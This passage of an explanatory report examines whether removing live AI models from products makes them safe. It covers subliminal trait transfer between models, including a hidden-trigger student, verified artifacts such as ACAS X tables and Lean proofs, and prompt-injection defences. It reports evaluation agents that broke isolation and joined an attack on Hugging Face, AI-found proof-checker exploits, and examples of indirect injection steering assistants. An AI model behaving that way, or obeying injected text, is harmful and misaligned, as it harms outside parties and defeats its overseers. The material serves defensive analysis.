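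The students in the last two results learned from more than the numbers, because the researchers also gave them the teacher's probabilities for other numbers it might have written. An ordinary dataset contains only text. The letter-counting student also had only text, so its result is a better guide to what a stored dataset can carry, although that student could already count letters weakly. The student with the hidden trigger is still worrying, because a company that tested it only with men's names would have found nothing wrong.

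### When the two models share a base

Cloud and colleagues found that the owl preference passed between models built on the same base model, but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. A model is a large set of numbers, and training adjusts the student's numbers to make its output more like the teacher's. Their mathematical explanation is that if the two models started with the same numbers, then under certain conditions an adjustment that makes the student better at copying the teacher's lists also makes it more like the teacher in general, including in its preference for owls. If they started with different numbers, there is no particular reason to expect this.

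Later work mostly supports this condition, with exceptions. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried to pass preferences for cats, dogs and tigers between Qwen and OLMo, two unrelated models, and found no transfer in either direction. Tang and colleagues tested many more combinations on small models and found some transfer. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students preferred the target animal more than any comparison student did, with a typical increase of 35 percentage points among them. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their training text in a different order, 19% of students passed that test, with a typical increase of 0.8 points. A few increases were much larger, up to 61 points, so choosing a different base model lowers the risk without removing it.

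A related experiment, phantom transfer, used ordinary written answers instead of numbers. The teacher model had a preference for something, such as the United Kingdom, and a filter removed answers that hinted at it. Student models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference, even when they were unrelated to the teacher. Feng and colleagues report that people and AI judges could often find subtle traces of the preference in the filtered text. So the imperfect filter was part of the problem, and a better one might help.

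With the number lists, a better reader may not help at all. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that kept only how often each number appeared. These random lists still produced 40% to 92% of the effect in one family of small models and 5% to 36% in another. The signal is a slight excess of some numbers across thousands of lists, which nobody would notice by reading them.

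Data that is safe for a person to read may therefore not be safe for a model to learn from. An editor can be right that 10,000 number lists are harmless to every human reader and still know very little about what happens if a company trains a model on them. The same applies to other kinds of text. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal learning in all eight new training tasks it tried, including summarising, although in that task the preference for one animal was passed on almost every time and the preference for another never was. It also proposes a way to detect and block the effect.

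We don't know how often this causes trouble outside experiments, where researchers gave the teacher the trait on purpose. The 300 bedtime stories are probably too few to pass much on, since most of these experiments used at least 10,000 examples. As a simple precaution, a company that buys a larger dataset can ask which model wrote it and train a model from a different family. Removing the live model doesn't reduce this hazard, because the student learns from the teacher's output after the teacher has stopped running.

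### The generator still runs at the developer

A product without a live model may still depend on one that runs in the maker's office. The model that wrote the story app ran there for days or weeks, possibly with more power than a chatbot in a toy would have. A toy's chatbot can say terrible things to a child, but a coding agent can typically change files, install packages and run programs, and may have access to the passwords for the maker's server.

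The risk that the model misbehaves while it runs therefore moves to build time. Prompt injection moves there too if the agent reads web pages or other people's code while it works, because an attacker can hide an instruction in them. The maker would be the first victim, but families could be next if the agent changes what goes into the app. A maker avoids most of these hazards if its model only writes stories from the staff's own prompts and has no access to anything else.

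*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* examines the same problem at a much larger company, an AI developer that uses coding agents on its own systems. It points out that reviewers judge each change separately, so a series of small changes could gradually weaken the company's security rules without any one of them looking wrong. Monitoring may also take half an hour to flag something an agent did in seconds. The analysis relies on public documents, so it identifies weak points in what companies have described but can't show how often anything goes wrong. A story-app maker with two programmers probably has fewer safeguards, but its agents also have less to damage.

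Models have already harmed outsiders without being part of a product. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that during an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another made contact, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation tested hacking skills, so an agent writing menus for a story app is much less likely to do anything similar.

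A model is easier to contain when it runs only at build time. The maker can run it on a separate computer that holds no customer data or passwords, and can inspect its output before copying anything out. The maker can also shut it down when the build is finished, whereas a live model has to keep running for as long as anyone uses the product. But the maker will start the model again for the next update that needs new code, and may give it different access that time.

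## When can a finished artifact be checked so well that its maker need not be trusted?

Anyone can check a solved Sudoku in a couple of minutes. If every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9, and the printed digits are still in place, the solution is right, even if it came from a liar or a faulty computer. The case for removing a live model from a product is strongest when someone can check the model's output this completely. The model does the hard part at build time, somebody checks the result, and only that result reaches users.

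A maker need not be trusted if the check on the finished artifact meets two conditions. The specification, or list of requirements, must rule out every harmful artifact, and the check must cover every case instead of a sample. Bedtime stories fail both conditions, because nobody can write exact rules for a story that is safe for a six-year-old, and editors miss mistakes. The number lists that taught a model to like owls failed only the first, because the check covered every list but tested for the wrong property.

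### A table computed before take-off

All large passenger aircraft carry a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. The current one, TCAS, follows rules that engineers wrote and adjusted by hand over decades. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) reported that nobody could justify some of these rules any more. It proposed that engineers describe the problem and let a computer work out the rules. That idea became ACAS X, a family of systems with versions for airliners, drones and helicopters (MGHPCC, *ACAS X*).

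Engineers give the computer an encounter model and a cost function. The encounter model contains the probabilities of where two nearby aircraft will go next, depending on what the system tells the pilot. The cost function assigns a numerical penalty to everything the engineers want to avoid. The penalty is large for a near-collision and small for an alert, and reversing an earlier instruction adds an extra penalty.

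The computer then uses dynamic programming, which solves a problem backwards from its end. As Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, explain, it divides the possible situations into a grid, starts at the moment of the potential collision, and moves back one time step at a time. In symbols, it calculates this for every situation:

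J(k, s) = min over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(k − 1, s′) ]

- s is the current situation, such as the difference in altitude and how fast each aircraft is climbing.
- k is the number of time steps left until the potential collision.
- a is an action, such as "climb", "descend" or no alert.
- C(s, a) is the immediate cost of taking that action.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′ one step later.
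- Σ adds up the results for every possible s′.
- J(k, s) is the lowest expected total cost from this point on. With no steps left, it is the cost of a collision if the aircraft have collided, and zero otherwise.

Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an alert carries a penalty of 10. In one situation, with one step left, there is a 30% chance of a collision if the system stays silent and a 2% chance if it tells the pilot to climb. Silence has an expected penalty of 0.30 × 1,000 = 300, and climbing has one of 10 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 30. The computer stores "climb" for that situation, along with the 30, which it needs to work out the best action one step earlier.

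The collision problem has more possible flight paths than there are particles in the universe. The computer never has to list them, because each stored value already reflects everything that could happen afterwards. Kochenderfer and colleagues produced a table of about 300 megabytes in about ten minutes on an ordinary desktop computer.

In flight, ACAS X estimates the situation from its sensors once a second and looks up the best action in the table rather than working out a new strategy on board. In simulations, it cut the risk of collision by 47% compared with TCAS and gave 40% fewer alerts.

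### Checking 649 billion entries

The 2010 report warned that engineers might not be able to read the optimised logic, so the safety community would need confidence in the method that produced it. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues later checked the table itself in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015).

1. They defined a near-collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.
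2. For each instruction the system can give, they wrote a formula for its safe region. If the other aircraft is in this region and the pilot follows the instruction, the two can't come that close.
3. They proved the formula correct with KeYmaera, a program that checks proofs about moving systems.
4. They compared the formula with the table's advice at 648,591,384,375 grid points.

The proof makes the last step feasible. The formula covers every future the assumptions allow, so a computer only has to do some arithmetic instead of simulating what might happen from each point.

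For pilots who react after three seconds, the ACAS X table gave advice that wasn't provably safe at 2.3% of the points, or about 15 billion, although better advice was available. The other 97.7% includes points where no advice could have been proved safe, so it isn't a safety score. Many of the 15 billion are false alarms, because the proof assumed that the pilot would follow one instruction forever, whereas ACAS X would often correct itself later. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), a longer version of the work, takes later instructions into account.

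But some of the errors were real. In one case, the pilot was climbing and would have safely crossed the other aircraft's altitude. The table's advice was not to climb, so the aircraft levelled off and was on course to collide about 20 seconds later. The main cause was an inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing, which the designers then began to improve. The optimisation method was sound but still produced a table with dangerous entries, which is a good reason to check the artifact as well as the method.

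The check covered the grid points but not the situations between them, where ACAS X blends the neighbouring entries. Jeannin and colleagues show that a blend can produce an instruction that isn't the best at any of the neighbouring points. They also left out the corrections ACAS X makes in flight, for example when the ground is close. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that doesn't turn, and another aircraft that flies in a straight line at constant speed. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, criticise such severe restrictions on the other aircraft because real aircraft don't obey them.

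### Who chooses the model and the costs?

Even a perfect check of the table would leave people relying on the encounter model, because the table was optimized for the situations engineers had described in that model. The 2012 version of ACAS X gave 38% more alerts than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways. Kochenderfer and colleagues attribute this to the model, which didn't explicitly include such approaches.

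In their simplified example, the model assumes that every pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond, so the best action in the last five seconds before a collision is to give no alert, since it would come too late. Some real pilots react faster, and the alert might save them. ACAS X therefore uses a range of reaction times. Pilots may also not follow the alert. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after TCAS told one pilot to climb and he descended, as the air traffic controller had instructed.

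The cost function matters just as much. In the example above, an alert costs a hundredth of a collision, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a collision by more than one percentage point. If the chance is 0.5%, the system stays silent, because silence has an expected cost of 5 and an alert at least 10. If the engineers raise the cost of a collision to 10,000, the expected cost of silence rises to 50, and an alert that removes the danger is the better choice. Both tables are mathematically correct. Choosing between them requires a judgment, which no proof can supply, about how many unnecessary alerts pilots will tolerate before they stop paying attention.

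This is still much better than having to trust 649 billion entries, because engineers can compare a model of pilots' behaviour with radar recordings and debate a short list of costs.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Checking a mathematical proof, unlike checking an aircraft, doesn't require predicting what a pilot will do. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail for a computer to check every step. A relatively small part of Lean, the kernel, does the final checking, and it applies the same checks whether a professor or an AI wrote the proof.

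On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and published a Lean proof. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The question is whether any combination of values satisfies all the conditions. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps, or about 10^30 for 100 variables.

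The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c greater than zero. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists, explains that OpenAI's method has an exponent of roughly n × log log n / √(log n), which is smaller than cn for large enough n, however small c is. Lance Fortnow, who wrote the post, hadn't verified the proof himself but thought it safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast".

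Lean's check settles whether the theorem follows from the definitions and Lean's basic axioms, but not whether it means what people think it means. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, emphasizes this distinction. If the theorem is about a logic puzzle, the kernel uses the definitions somebody wrote and can't check whether they describe the puzzle correctly.

Those definitions are complicated for results about running time, as Fortnow had described two weeks earlier in Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026). It is obvious on paper that a computer can quickly combine two strings bit by bit, but proving this in Lean requires a detailed description of the machine and its steps. If that description accidentally allowed the machine to do unlimited work in a single step, the refutation would be easy to prove, and Lean would accept the proof even though it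 had nothing to do with real computers.

A person therefore has to read the formal statement. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien published such a check, *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the day after the announcement. He found that the statement correctly expresses the intended result, but with a weaker bound than the paper's. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the Lean version has (log log n)² where the paper has log log n. Either bound refutes the hypothesis, but it would have been wrong to claim that Lean had verified the paper's exact bound.

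Szeider also calculated when the method becomes faster than trying every combination. The version with the paper's best bound needs at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store a puzzle that big. The theorem is true, but a delivery company that bought the method to plan its routes would gain nothing from it, because "faster for large enough n" does not imply faster on problems of practical size.

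There are now good reasons to believe the refutation even without Lean. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) gave another simplification a month later. OpenAI also arranged for three experts to study its proof, including Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who introduced the hypothesis in 1999.

### When the checker has a bug

A false theorem can also get through if the checker is faulty, and people found several faults in Lean in the summer of 2026.

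The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Malicious code could use the bug to get any theorem accepted, though Lean's strictest checking procedure still worked. A few days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. The disproof was invalid, but the kernel accepted it because of another bug. *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that this second bug could defeat even the strictest procedure. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers' account that they released a fix one hour after receiving a report.

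In September, the security company Trail of Bits got Lean to display its usual check marks beside a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was far too short to be valid. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the fault was outside the kernel, in a function that cuts pieces out of text.

Lean's developers now advise treating unreviewed AI-written proofs like malicious ones. In the strictest procedure, a person writes the theorem in a separate, trusted file. A tool called comparator then builds the AI's proof in a sealed-off environment, runs it through Lean's kernel again, and checks that it proves the theorem in the trusted file. This stops an AI from substituting a different theorem unnoticed, but the person can still state the wrong theorem in the trusted file.

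A second checker also helps if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. An independent checker called nanoda didn't have the bug behind the false Collatz proof. However, Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit one bug in Lean and a different one in nanoda, which nanoda's developers have since fixed. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) introduced another checker that is itself written in Lean, so researchers can also prove things about the checker. It can check all of Lean's main mathematics library and takes only 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel.

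These bugs are worrying, especially because AI is good at finding them. But they are in a few proof checkers that many experts use and examine, and fixing a bug protects every proof people check afterwards. Reviewing bedtime stories is different, because an editor who learns to spot one dangerous story still has to read all the others.

### A program with a proof

Lean can also check proofs about ordinary software. In 2026, ten AI agents built lean-zip, a program that compresses files, and proved that parts of it work. One of the main theorems is that if you compress any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompress it, you get the original data back. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test in which Claude was asked to attack the program after the proofs were removed. Over a weekend, Claude ran it more than 105 million times on inputs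 designed to break it.

Claude found no memory errors in the program's own code, which is impressive because such errors have been a problem in compression software for decades. It did find two other bugs, one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses, and one in the part of lean-zip that reads archives, which the agents hadn't proved anything about. A 156-byte file could crash the program if the size recorded for its contents was in the exabytes.

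The theorem that decompression recovers the original data is also an incomplete specification. A program that returns its input unchanged satisfies it without compressing anything. The agents proved other properties of lean-zip as well, but someone who asked only for this theorem could have received a useless program with a valid proof.

The maker of the story app could use proofs to check some of its software. For example, a programmer can state the rule "No parent can open another family's reading history" exactly and prove that the server's code follows it. This would rule out a type of flaw that coding agents rarely avoid unless someone mentions it. The proof would cover every possible request to the server, including ones that no tester would think of, but it wouldn't prevent an employee from copying the database onto a laptop.

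### Proposals to make advanced AI safe this way

Several researchers have proposed using powerful AI only through products that people can check. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that this is the only way to guarantee that advanced AI is safe. People would write the requirements, an AI would produce a system and a proof that it meets them, and a simple program would check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI or understand the proof. If a neural network had already learned a useful skill, other tools might turn what it had learned into ordinary code, which is easier to verify.

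Extracting programs from trained neural networks has worked on a small scale. In *Opening the AI Black Box*, Michaud and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on 62 simple computing tasks and automatically converted the networks for 32 of those tasks into correct Python programs. Nobody has done anything similar for a whole language model, and much of the knowledge in such a model may not fit into a short program.

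*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a more general framework with three parts. A world model describes how an AI system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For ACAS X, the world model is the equations for how aircraft move, the specification is the definition of a near-collision, and the verification is the KeYmaera proof together with the comparison that followed. The framework also allows for AI systems that keep running after release, so a product can have both a safety proof and a live model.

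In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objected that proofs about code don't give strong guarantees about the physical world, because we can't model the world accurately enough. To prove that a new drug is harmless, for example, you would need a model of the human body that includes everything that could go wrong, and nobody has one.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a guarantee is only as good as its world model. They answer that experts can inspect the model, and that it can allow for ignorance by covering a range of possibilities instead of a single prediction. This seems right for narrow problems such as collision avoidance, where the physics is well understood and "too close" has an exact definition. But even there, the early proofs assumed that the other aircraft wouldn't turn. Dickson's objection seems much harder to answer for the harm that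 a chatbot's advice might do, because there is no definition of that harm to start from.

Another obstacle in 2023 was that proofs took an enormous amount of work, which AI has since greatly reduced. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025) tested whether language models could write programs with proofs for thousands of exact specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the specifications in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but on only 27% in Lean. By 2026, AI had produced lean-zip and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. People still have to decide whether the specification is what they want.

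### Studying a model without deploying it

Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes microscope AI, an idea Hubinger credits to Chris Olah. This proposal goes further in removing the model, because nobody ever deploys it. Developers train the model to make predictions, then use interpretability tools to work out what it has learned about the world. People use that knowledge to make their own decisions.

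This would eliminate the hazards of a model that talks to users or acts for them, but not those of the model in the laboratory. Hubinger was concerned that a model might develop its own goals during training, so developers would have to look for signs of this as well as for useful knowledge. This approach would also be slower, because people would have to understand each discovery before they could use it, and a company that simply deployed its model might get ahead of them.

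Chess is a small example of how this could work. Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from AlphaZero, an AI that had taught itself to play better than any human. They taught these concepts to four grandmasters using example positions, and all four then did better on new positions involving the same ideas. A grandmaster could then use the concepts in a tournament with no AI running.

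The researchers scored the grandmasters by whether they chose AlphaZero's moves, so the test measured how well they had learned its ideas. It didn't independently check that the ideas were good. In chess that hardly matters, since AlphaZero's results are evidence of its good judgement and anyone can try the ideas in a game. If a model had learned a new theory about which patients need surgery, doctors would have no automatic way to check it and would have to test it in a clinical trial, like any other theory.

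## What does removing free-text input eliminate?

A maker can also leave the live model running and restrict what users can tell it. A story app might replace its text box with pictures of a dragon, a castle and a few dozen other things, so that a child can't ask for anything else. Users can then no longer manipulate the model by typing, and they give away much less private information. But a stranger's words may still reach the model in other ways, and the model still writes text that nobody has read before the child does. The child also loses her easiest way of telling the app that something is wrong.

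### How words reach a model

A text box is only one of the channels that can carry words to a model.

| Channel | Who chooses the words | If the maker removes only the text box |
|---|---|---|
| Typing | The user | Closed |
| Speech | The user, or anyone near the microphone | Still open |
| Images | Whoever made the picture, which may contain writing | Still open |
| Profile names | The user, when signing up | Still open if the model receives the name |
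| Uploaded files | Whoever wrote the file or chose its filename | Still open |
| Web pages, emails, reviews and calendar entries that the model looks up | Mostly strangers | Still open |

A microphone or a name field is enough to make a claim of "no free-text input" false. If a story app passes the child's name to a live model along with the other instructions, the name field works as a small text box. The maker can easily fix this by having the model write the story with a placeholder, which ordinary software then replaces with the name.

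A product with no free-text input may still use a model that reads text written by other people, which can expose it to indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, such as a customer who tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a huge discount. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker supplies something that the model reads while working for somebody else. For example, a hotel's description might contain an instruction to always book that hotel, and a travel assistant might obey it.

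Closing every channel that users can write in eliminates direct prompt injection. It also protects users from attackers who try to trick them into pasting in a malicious prompt, because they have nowhere to paste it. It does not prevent indirect prompt injection as long as a live model reads text written by strangers.

Indirect injection remains a serious problem for current models. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, combined 40 long tasks with 56 attack scenarios and tested 19 models in 41,824 runs. A substantial fraction of the attacks changed what the agents did. The agents rarely refused openly, and greater capability alone didn't make a model resistant. Safety filters made for chatbots also did poorly at detecting instructions hidden in the material an agent was working with. A company that removes its chat window but keeps its chat filter may therefore miss attacks hidden in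 the material its model still reads.

Giving the model stronger instructions was the best single defence in the benchmark, but the effect on ordinary work varied between models. This defence still relies on the model to follow the right instructions.

### Letting the model choose from a list

Other defences are meant to work even when an attacker has fooled the model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six. All six follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, the system around it must make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action.

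The simplest is the action-selector, in which the model only picks from a fixed list.

1. The maker writes a list of permitted actions.
2. The user makes a request in ordinary language.
3. The model picks an action from the list.
4. Ordinary software carries out the action and gives the user the result. The model never sees the result.

A shop's chatbot might have three actions: show a link to the customer's last order, open the password settings, or open the payment settings. Similarly, in the story app, a child could ask aloud for a story about a dragon who is afraid of the dark, and a model would pick one of the 300 stored stories. Somebody who manipulated the model could change which story the child gets, but only to another story the editor had approved.

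This protection requires software that rejects any answer not on the list. The model must also not read the results of an action, because instructions in a web page, for example, could influence it. If the model fills in part of an action itself, an attacker's words can get back in there. Each action must also be safe no matter who triggers it. For example, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that a shop's customers log in before the chatbot can return an order, so that nobody can return someone else's.

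Removing free-text input gives up much of what makes a language model useful. For an assistant that searches and sorts a person's files, most of the work would go into writing the list of commands, and the assistant would lose most of its ability to find things from a vague description. Products designed this way also refuse reasonable requests that their makers didn't foresee.

Choosing among approved texts can also do harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a chatbot that answers questions about a medicine by showing passages from its official leaflet. Every passage is genuine, but a user's prompt could still lead the model to leave out the warning about who must not take the medicine. A bedtime story is less vulnerable because the app shows all of it. A maker that offers leaflets could have the software always show the essential warnings, whatever the model picks.

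### What the other designs give up

The other five designs let the model do more, and so leave an attacker more to work with.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do | What the maker gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of actions before reading untrusted text | Change the content of an action, such as the wording of an email | Plans that depend on what the model finds along the way |
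| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the attacker's own document wrongly accepted | Tasks that don't split into separate documents and simple answers |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text, and another reads the text but has no tools | Corrupt the text that the reading model produces | A planner that can react to what the text says |
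| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then handles the untrusted text | Change the content that passes through the program | The chance to look at the results and change course |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's words once the model has turned them into a request | Distort the request itself | Replies that take account of everything the user wrote |

Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to her boss. Under plan-then-execute, the assistant commits to reading the calendar and sending one email to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can't add a second recipient, but it can change the email's contents, which the boss may believe.

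Map-reduce is stricter. If an assistant has to find this month's invoices among thousands of files, a separate copy of the model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can be wrongly counted as an invoice, but its author could have achieved the same thing by sending a fake invoice. The file can't affect the others because a yes or no can't carry an instruction, which is also why a child's tap on a picture is safe.

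A maker can sometimes keep the text box and remove free text at a later step. In one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' examples, patients describe their symptoms in their own words, and a model turns the description into a form with no open-ended answers. The model that later explains the diagnosis receives none of the patient's own words, so the patient can't use them to give it instructions. But a symptom that doesn't fit the form may be lost.

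*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) argues that published tests make defences like these look better than they are. In AgentDojo, the most popular benchmark, only 6 of the 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan or its permissions. An agent with a fixed plan therefore scores well, even though in real use a missing piece of software could stop it halfway. The benchmarks also use attacks written in advance, whereas a real attacker can study the defence and adapt.

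They propose letting plans change but strictly limiting what can influence the change. If a model has to judge whether a new plan is safe, it should see only a short, structured summary and none of the untrusted text. When the user's wishes are ambiguous, the system should ask her. That last suggestion has the same weakness as the editor's review, because tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions.

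Xiang and colleagues write about general-purpose agents and explicitly exclude agents with predefined workflows. Their criticism therefore hardly applies to a model that only picks one of 300 stories. It applies much more to a company that sells an assistant for any office task and calls it secure because the assistant plans before it reads.

### How many screens does a menu have?

An editor can see every button in a menu, but the choices can combine into a very large number of paths. In a story with ten steps and five choices at each, a child can take 5^10 = 9,765,625 paths. Whether an editor can review the story depends on how many different screens those paths contain.

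If each screen depends only on the step and the choice the child has just made, there is one opening screen and five possible screens after each of the ten choices. That makes 51 screens, which an editor can read in under an hour at a minute each.

If each screen depends on every choice so far, the paths never rejoin. There are 5 screens after the first choice, 25 after the second, and 9,765,625 after the tenth. Including the opening screen, there are 12,207,031 screens in total. At one minute each, reading them would take about 203,000 hours, or roughly a century of full-time work.

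Many stories fall in between because their later screens depend on a few earlier events. If later screens vary with whether the child picked up a lantern, the maker needs up to two versions of each, or about 100 screens in total. Each further yes-or-no fact can double that number. With ten such facts there could be 51 × 1,024 = 52,224 screens, which would take 870 hours to read. Adding choices increases the total much less than tracking more facts, since offering ten choices at each step instead of five would only raise the 51 screens to 101.

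Screens that are harmless separately can be harmful together, like the stored phrases about the blue bottle. In the 51-screen story, 1,175 pairs of screens can occur on the same path. Checking all these pairs would take about 20 hours, less than the 25 hours the editor needed for the 300 ordinary stories.

None of these calculations applies if a live model writes the screens as the child goes along, because the buttons limit what the child can ask for but not what the model can write. Two children who press the same ten buttons may get different stories, so even a list of 12 million screens would be incomplete.

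### Character.AI's Stories

Character.AI is an app where people talk to AI characters, many created by other users. In November 2025 it stopped letting under-18s have open-ended chats and introduced a format called Stories. According to Engadget's *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots*, players choose two or three characters and a genre, and write their own premise or have the app generate one. The AI guides the story, and players decide what happens at each branch.

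In TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*, the reviewer tried a ready-made template. The story took him through fixed points with three choices at each, and he couldn't talk freely with the characters. He found this a bit restrictive but called the format safe, though one person trying one template isn't enough to show that it is.

It isn't entirely clear how much of a story was written before a player opened it. TestingCatalog's *Character AI tests new Stories feature ahead of official release* described an early version that seemed to generate new parts as the user swiped. TestingCatalog's *Character AI Stories beta introduces genre selection and path selection* found that a later test version still started from a prompt the user typed. The released product may differ, but Vodafone's *Character.ai*, a guide for parents, also says the AI describes a scene and the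 user picks from set choices. A live model probably writes at least the stories that start from a new premise.

If so, different stories within the same format satisfy different claims:

| How the story starts | Everything offline? | No inference at run time? | No free text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player writes a premise | No | No | No |
| The app generates a premise | No | No | Yes |
| The player picks a template with every screen stored in advance | Yes | Yes | Yes |

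The last row describes what a template could be, since nothing published establishes that Character.AI stored every screen of its templates.

A typed premise still gives a player much less opportunity to manipulate the model than a chat does. The player writes it before the story begins, so a filter has one message to check. In a chat, a user can see how the model responds and try again for hours, and some toys' filters weaken as a conversation goes on. Stories therefore reduces manipulation by typing, but eliminates it only for players who can't write a premise. It probably also reduces attachment, because a teenager can't confide in a character by choosing one of three plot twists. Output remains unpredictable wherever a live model writes the scenes.

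Removing the teenagers' text box also did not remove what other users had already typed. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, points out that anyone can create a chatbot on the platform, and that teenagers can still make videos, stories and streams with characters. Internet Matters, which advises parents on online safety, found characters depicting the sex offenders Jeffrey Epstein and Ghislaine Maxwell. Under-18s couldn't chat with these characters but could see their opening messages, which can contain disturbing scenarios.

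### Private information

People tell chatbots things they may not tell anyone else, and the company that runs the chatbot usually keeps a copy. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for sale, including its users' conversations. The auction covered the chats of 2.1 million minors (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). The attorneys general of 41 states and Washington, D.C. opposed the sale of user data. Maryland's attorney general said that children had trusted the chatbots with their "innermost thoughts and deepest fears" (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

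The company has since named a buyer that will keep running the platform (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). It says the buyer will receive adults' accounts and chat histories, but not under-18 accounts or their data. The bankruptcy court still has to approve the sale, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

Removing free-text input prevents new disclosures, but existing ones remain until someone deletes them. The company ended teenagers' open-ended chats a year before the auction but still held the old ones. If teenagers had only ever been able to tap buttons, it would have had no confessions of theirs to sell.

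Taps can also reveal personal information. A child who picks a story about divorce every night for two weeks has told the app something about her family, though much less than if she had described what was happening at home. Removing free-text input therefore reduces the leakage of user data but doesn't eliminate it.

### Distress that users can't report

Without a text box, users lose a way to ask for help. If an app offers only a dragon and a castle, a child who is being hurt at home can't say so. Users also can't correct a misunderstanding. If a symptom checker offers only "headache" and "stomach ache", a user with chest pain has no correct answer to choose. A "none of these" button would at least show the maker that the menu lacked an option the user needed.

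How much users lose depends on what the product would have done with their words. Earlier mental health chatbots often did very little with them. *An Overview of Chatbot-Based Mobile Mental Health Apps* found that none of the chatbots it examined had a sophisticated way of detecting an emergency. Some reacted to a few keywords such as "suicide", but otherwise users had to tell the app they were in crisis.

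Some chatbots have responded terribly to reports of abuse. In *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a professional told the Wysa chatbot that she was being abused, and it suggested a grounding exercise, a technique for calming down. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* recounts a test in which someone posing as a child told a mental health chatbot about being raped. The chatbot replied that this showed how much the child cared about connection, which was "really kind of beautiful". A child who gets such a reply may be less likely to tell anyone else, so providing a text box that nobody competent reads could be worse than not providing one.

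Products built on large language models understand more but have done badly in tests. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* cites a study in which widely used models responded inappropriately to about one in five clinically sensitive prompts. In the largest test of how mental health and other chatbots handle suicidal thoughts, none of the 29 chatbots met the criteria for an acceptable response. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reports that, in what appears to be the same test, 48% of the apps never directed suicidal users to emergency services.

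These results don't show whether scripted or open systems are better at noticing a crisis. Many of the models are out of date, and *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* notes that most studies send a chatbot a single message written by a researcher. A teenager may take an hour to say what is wrong. The review that reported the 48% covers 11 studies and concludes that the technology matters less than whether a chatbot's makers designed it for clinical use. That is plausible, but the studies differ too much to isolate the effect of design.

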